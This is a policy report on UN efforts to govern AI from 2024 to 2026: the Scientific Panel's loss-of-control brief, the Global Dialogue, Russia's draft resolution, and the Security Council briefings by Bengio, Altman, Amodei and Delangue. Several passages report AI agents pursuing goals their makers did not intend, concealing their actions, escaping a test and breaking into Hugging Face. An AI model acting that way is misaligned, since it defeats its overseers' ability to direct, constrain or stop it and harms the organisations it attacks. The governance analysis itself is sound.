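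In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's release accompanying the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to do so. The release said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It did not predict a severe case, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

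The members drew the obvious lesson that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. They described practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as starting points, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

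Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the model, and had neglected company liability, an established remedy. They also criticised the Panel as opaque and asked why it had picked this incident as its first subject.

The Panel did address the company's conduct, naming poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But Tucker and colleagues have a point about priorities. If the main problem is how developers train models, governments will look to research and technical safeguards, whereas if it is negligence, they can use existing courts and regulators. The two explanations are compatible, since a company could be liable for deploying an agent whose behaviour nobody fully understands. The complaint about opacity is harder to answer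 without the kind of published procedures Britain had requested in February.

### The first Dialogue

The first full Dialogue was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, which gave delegations less than a week to study the Preliminary Report after it came out. The Assembly had held an informal briefing on the Panel on 19 June, according to a United Nations transcript. El Salvador and Estonia were the Dialogue's co-chairs, and more than 30 Panel members planned to attend.

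The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, as the resolution required, rather than an agreement between governments. This made the meeting easier to hold, because no state had to defend or block a text. It also meant that no government had accepted the summary's conclusions, and within months states were arguing over how Russia had quoted it in a draft resolution.

### Money, independence and overlap

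The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". It also invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, provided these were made public. Mishra and Manger pointed out that the UN was cutting its staff at the time, and that its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, had only a handful of secure posts. They called for clear rules on vetting donors, since a technology company might use its money to gain political influence or privileged access to markets.

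The first list of donors partly eases that concern, because it includes no AI company. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. But it added that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors, which confirms how much a supposedly universal body depends on a few contributors. It did not publish the amounts they gave.

Each member of the Panel, as a UN "expert on mission", has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The editors who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration. The rest of the secretariat is less independent of the UN. Its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, is Guterres's envoy for technology, and most of the rapporteurs came from UN agencies, including the ITU and UNESCO, which have their own AI programmes.

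Overlap with existing work is also a reasonable worry. The OECD already tracks AI policy, the Council of Europe has a binding convention, and governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, another review of the research. Mishra and Manger reply that the UN can build on this work and open it to countries that had no part in it. That is a stronger defence of the Dialogue than of the Panel, because a scientific finding does not become more accurate when more governments take part. The Panel's advantage is more political, because a government that distrusts a review by rich countries may accept one from scientists whom the Assembly appointed.

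### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026, Russia brought a draft on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee. Its stated purpose was to take stock of their first year and confirm states' support. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 each had more than a hundred co-sponsors.

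The Russian draft resolution has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. In it, states would affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI and call for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. They would also declare that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system. The coordinating role is consistent with Russia's opposition in 2023 to any supranational overseer of AI, because it leaves the decisions with governments.

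The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count reported by EconoTimes. Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. With 47, the total is 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. The committee must have voted by late on 24 November, New York time, because Kommersant had published the result by then. EconoTimes gives the day of the vote as 25 November, which is the date on the UN press release.

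The opponents gave several reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. РАПСИ mentions complaints about the attention to open-source technology, which may be what the Americans meant. Open-source models were already on the Dialogue's list of subjects in the resolution that Washington had let pass in 2025.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun.
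- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said his delegation had removed the most disputed passages after complaints about parallel negotiations and selective quotation from the co-chairs' summary. He denied wanting to split the consensus and accused Western states of using procedure to hide their opposition to helping developing countries and to curbing the power of a few companies and states.

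The procedural objection had some merit. The Assembly had already asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to look for common understandings in 2027, and a resolution adopted a year earlier would give one side agreed language to quote in those talks. Support for the draft did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Mexico voted for it but asked states to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Cuba defended the draft's aim of giving developing countries a role in making the rules.

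The opponents had different reasons for their votes and disagreed about the Panel itself. The European Union had backed the members' appointment in February, while the United States had opposed it.

The plenary was due to consider the draft in December 2026. The draft will probably pass there too unless many states change their votes.

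## The Security Council's later meetings on AI, December 2024 to November 2026

While the Assembly was setting up the Panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council continued to discuss AI but created nothing comparable. It held four formal meetings mainly about AI between December 2024 and November 2026. Members also organised informal Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates had organised one in December 2023 on how AI affects hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and the Republic of Korea organised another on 4 April 2025 on using safe and inclusive AI to maintain peace, according to Security Council Report.

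### The American meeting of December 2024

The United States called a meeting for 19 December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and the members discussed what AI means for international peace and security, as Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records. António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, briefed them.

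At that point the United States was still a leading sponsor of UN texts on AI. China complained about access to the technology. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs it. He also said that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers", probably referring to American restrictions on technology and investment, which he had attacked at the Assembly in July. By raising them in the Council, he presented a trade dispute as a matter of peace and security, and he did so again in 2026. The members adopted no text.

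### The Korean open debate of September 2025

An open debate on AI was the main event of the Republic of Korea's Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it on the 24th, and Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi briefed the Council, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bengio became a co-chair of the Panel later, as it had no members at the time of the debate.

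South Korea asked states how they ensured responsible use of AI, including in their armed forces. It also asked what role the Council should have in using the technology's benefits and reducing its risks, according to the UN description of the meeting. States outside the Council could answer too. Speakers included António Costa, president of the European Council, and Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister.

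Guterres called AI a "double-edged sword". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that he said it could help the UN prevent conflicts and protect people if used well. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* adds that he warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and the concentration of technological power. He also repeated his demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

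The main disagreement was over whether the world needs some central form of AI governance or whether national rules are enough. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he gave two reasons. He considered existential risk an "ideological fixation", so he saw little need for global rules. He also wanted American AI to become the world's benchmark, with partner countries building their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure.

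Ma Zhaoxu, China's vice foreign minister, took nearly the opposite view. He said countries urgently needed a consensus on global governance and offered President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative as a guide, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

Each position suited the country that held it. If most of the world uses American systems, American companies and regulators will set many of the rules without a treaty. China has more to gain from a process in which developing countries, many of which backed its 2024 resolution, have a large share of the votes. These interests don't make either government's argument wrong, but they help explain why the technical briefings did little to change either position. The Council again adopted no text.

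### Why France called the meeting of September 2026

On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Three weeks later, during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, France used its Council presidency to hold a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report's judgement that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. The British AI minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents in several organisations had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend.

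Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting on 23 September. He later argued in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the incidents showed models could act outside the limits their designers had set, which made them a real threat. The incidents had happened even though the companies had promised to secure their models better, he said, and it would be naive to assume governments knew of every such case.

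France also had a legal argument for bringing this to the Council. As the Center on International Cooperation summarised it, AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and some of that expertise can help people build weapons, so the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. This was a more specific answer than Britain had given in 2023, when Russia complained that nobody had shown a concrete link. But France's argument about dual-use knowledge fits a terrorist who asks a model for help better than it fits an agent that escapes from a test, the kind of incident that led to the meeting.

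### What the four briefers proposed

Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. No Chinese company took part in the briefings. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists the same four invited speakers as the French official quoted the day before in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

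Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. He also proposed international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI, which would require companies to get official permission before going ahead with their most capable systems.

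Of the four, Bengio was the most critical of the companies. He told the ambassadors that the developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution. He acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down, and said they can.

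**Sam Altman** said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Like Bengio, he wanted incidents reported quickly and accurately. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new weaknesses. He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

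Dario Amodei warned of misuse, especially for biological weapons, and of AI that improves faster than its developers can control it. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said states would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify what they can do. He also asked for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

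**Clément Delangue**, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, told the Council that the attackers were AI systems but that his company had also used AI to defend itself, which he thought more important. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. His example complicates the case for tighter controls, since a model that refuses to help an attacker may also refuse to help the victim. Restrictions could still be justified, but a standard for frontier AI would have to give defenders some way round them.

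The proposals overlap a good deal on measurement and incident reporting, which would probably be the easiest parts to negotiate. They differ most importantly on who decides whether a system is safe enough. Under Altman's rule against building without strong evidence, a company could go on much as before if it judged the evidence itself. Bengio's licence would give the decision to someone outside the company. Amodei's verification system could also provide an outside check, depending on whether states could act on the results.

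### How the permanent members answered

The five permanent members agreed that AI carried risks but disagreed about whether those risks called for new international rules and which countries would write them.

**France** wanted states to write common rules for AI at the UN, with stronger oversight and a global governance mechanism. Barrot argued that AI's abilities should not develop faster than people can understand, assess and control them. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes.

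The United Kingdom agreed that companies could not regulate themselves. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the executives were asking governments to step in and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He wanted companies to be more transparent and governments better prepared for accidents. But he planned to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. That group includes the main AI powers and is easier to manage than the whole UN, but it leaves out most of the countries the Dialogue was created to include.

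The United States opposed new global rules. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" the development of AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits of American technology. The Center on International Cooperation quoted him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had earlier called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" while Altman and Amodei were on their way to ask the UN for such oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

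The Center on International Cooperation also noted a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. Washington could therefore accept a limited arrangement with its main rival while rejecting a UN structure in which many other governments would have a say. Kratsios's argument had also changed a little since 2025, when he dismissed existential risk as a fixation. In 2026 he argued that concern about control did not justify a pause or new global structures, which was easier to defend after a summer of incidents.

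**China** wanted more governance through the UN and fewer restrictions on trade in AI. Fu said every country had the right to choose AI products according to its needs and the market. He objected to exclusive technological blocs that force others to take sides, saying they slow progress, harm smaller countries' development and split technical standards. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of his speech, he said the resulting incompatible systems would themselves become a security risk. He recommended open-source models, better cross-border emergency response and action against terrorists who misuse AI. He asked states to be cautious with military AI, avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans.

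Fu called the UN the main channel for global AI governance, but he also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He described this organisation, which China had initiated, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. It could complement the UN, but it also gives China an institution of its own to promote if UN talks go badly, much as Britain has the G20. Fu's defence of open-source models also serves a commercial interest, because Chinese developers rely heavily on that approach.

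Russia agreed that humans must control AI, but its deputy ambassador said each state should set its own controls. According to Xinhua, the deputy ambassador also said any international dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Russia and the United States therefore both resisted outside authority over their AI policies. Holding talks between governments would limit the influence of companies and independent scientists, who had given all four of the day's briefings. Requiring consensus would in practice give every participating government a veto, including the many without one in the Council.

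No resolution or statement appears in the published accounts of the meeting. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. The American and Russian speeches make it doubtful that the effort is irreversible. But France did get the heads of two leading AI companies to ask governments for common standards in front of the countries best able to impose them.

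### The expert group and the debate of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security held its first meeting, UN News reported. It is the closest the members have come to the working group that Yi Zeng suggested in 2023. Because the group is informal, it cannot take decisions for the Council. It could still give diplomats regular contact with specialists, whom they otherwise meet mainly when a Council president invites some to a meeting. It could also keep the work going whichever country holds the presidency that month.

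Six days later, Latvia held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. It was broader than France's meeting, covering drones and disinformation as well as AI. The week before, about 100 countries had tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres called again for those negotiations to begin urgently, though his 2026 deadline was only weeks away.

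On civilian AI, the Secretary-General mainly asked for common baselines for frontier systems, along with shared methods of evaluating and verifying their risks and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted countries to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Companies would have to answer for their systems, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do for theirs.

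He did not explain in detail what a baseline would require. It might be a minimum set of tests before release, or a level of security every frontier developer has to meet. Altman and Amodei had asked for something similar in September, so the leading companies would have trouble opposing the general idea. Choosing an institution to set baselines is harder. Guterres told the Council that states must use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, but the Panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends in a nonbinding summary. Governments would have to give one of them a stronger mandate or negotiate the baselines somewhere else.

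He said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace. He thought the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility, which applies above all to the United States and China. He also warned that AI had set off an uncontrolled race, that parties cannot agree on peace if they disagree about what is real, and that connecting AI to nuclear command systems was likely to lead to catastrophe.

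Fu again supported the UN as the main channel. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he asked states not to stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, and that he opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other countries. Guterres asked for common limits on the most powerful systems, while Fu spoke mostly about access to them. A government can support both, but Fu's points would not require Chinese developers to change anything.

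### Whether the Council is the right place

The Council has still produced very little formal output on AI. Before the November debate, UN News listed only one earlier Council position on technology among its key facts. In that position, from 2021, members recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, but they did not set a rule about frontier AI. The veto helps to explain why the Council has discussed AI more than it has regulated it, since a veto can block a binding order but not a discussion.

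After the 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, found it ironic that a body whose permanent membership dates from 1945 should try to deal with a technology that moves faster than diplomatic consensus. The veto is probably a greater difficulty than speed, since the Council can act within a day when its permanent members agree, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of the five permanent members are the countries whose companies lead in AI, and each could veto a measure that constrained its own developers. Countries without a veto might reasonably ask why those two should judge which systems threaten everyone else.

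The veto is also an argument in the Council's favour. The Assembly can easily pass a resolution on frontier AI without the United States, but the resolution would then lack the support of the government with the most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic. A Council decision would be much harder to get, because Washington and Beijing would both have to at least acquiesce. It would also be much more useful, because it would have that acquiescence and all member states would have to carry it out.

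*Aware but Unwired* identifies a problem that would remain even if the permanent members got along. The Council usually deals with conduct it can attribute to an identifiable actor. With AI, a private company may have built the system, its workings may be hard to observe, and it may have acted without anyone's orders. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and damages a hospital network abroad, it isn't obvious whom the Council should sanction. Members have also done little to work out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter.

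The report finds no consensus among the permanent members for a new Council body on AI, and recommends adapting what exists. The Council could hold regular briefings, include AI in its work on particular countries, and ask its existing experts to watch for violations that involve AI. These steps would help the Council learn more about AI in wars it already follows, but would do less about an accident at a company in a country at peace.

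For that, the Council would have to tell states to regulate activity on their own territory, as it did in resolution 1540 of 2004, when it ordered all states to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could impose Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons in the same way, since none of the five permanent members would want to defend such use in public. It could not impose Bengio's proposed licensing of frontier AI, at least while the United States holds to the position Kratsios stated in September.
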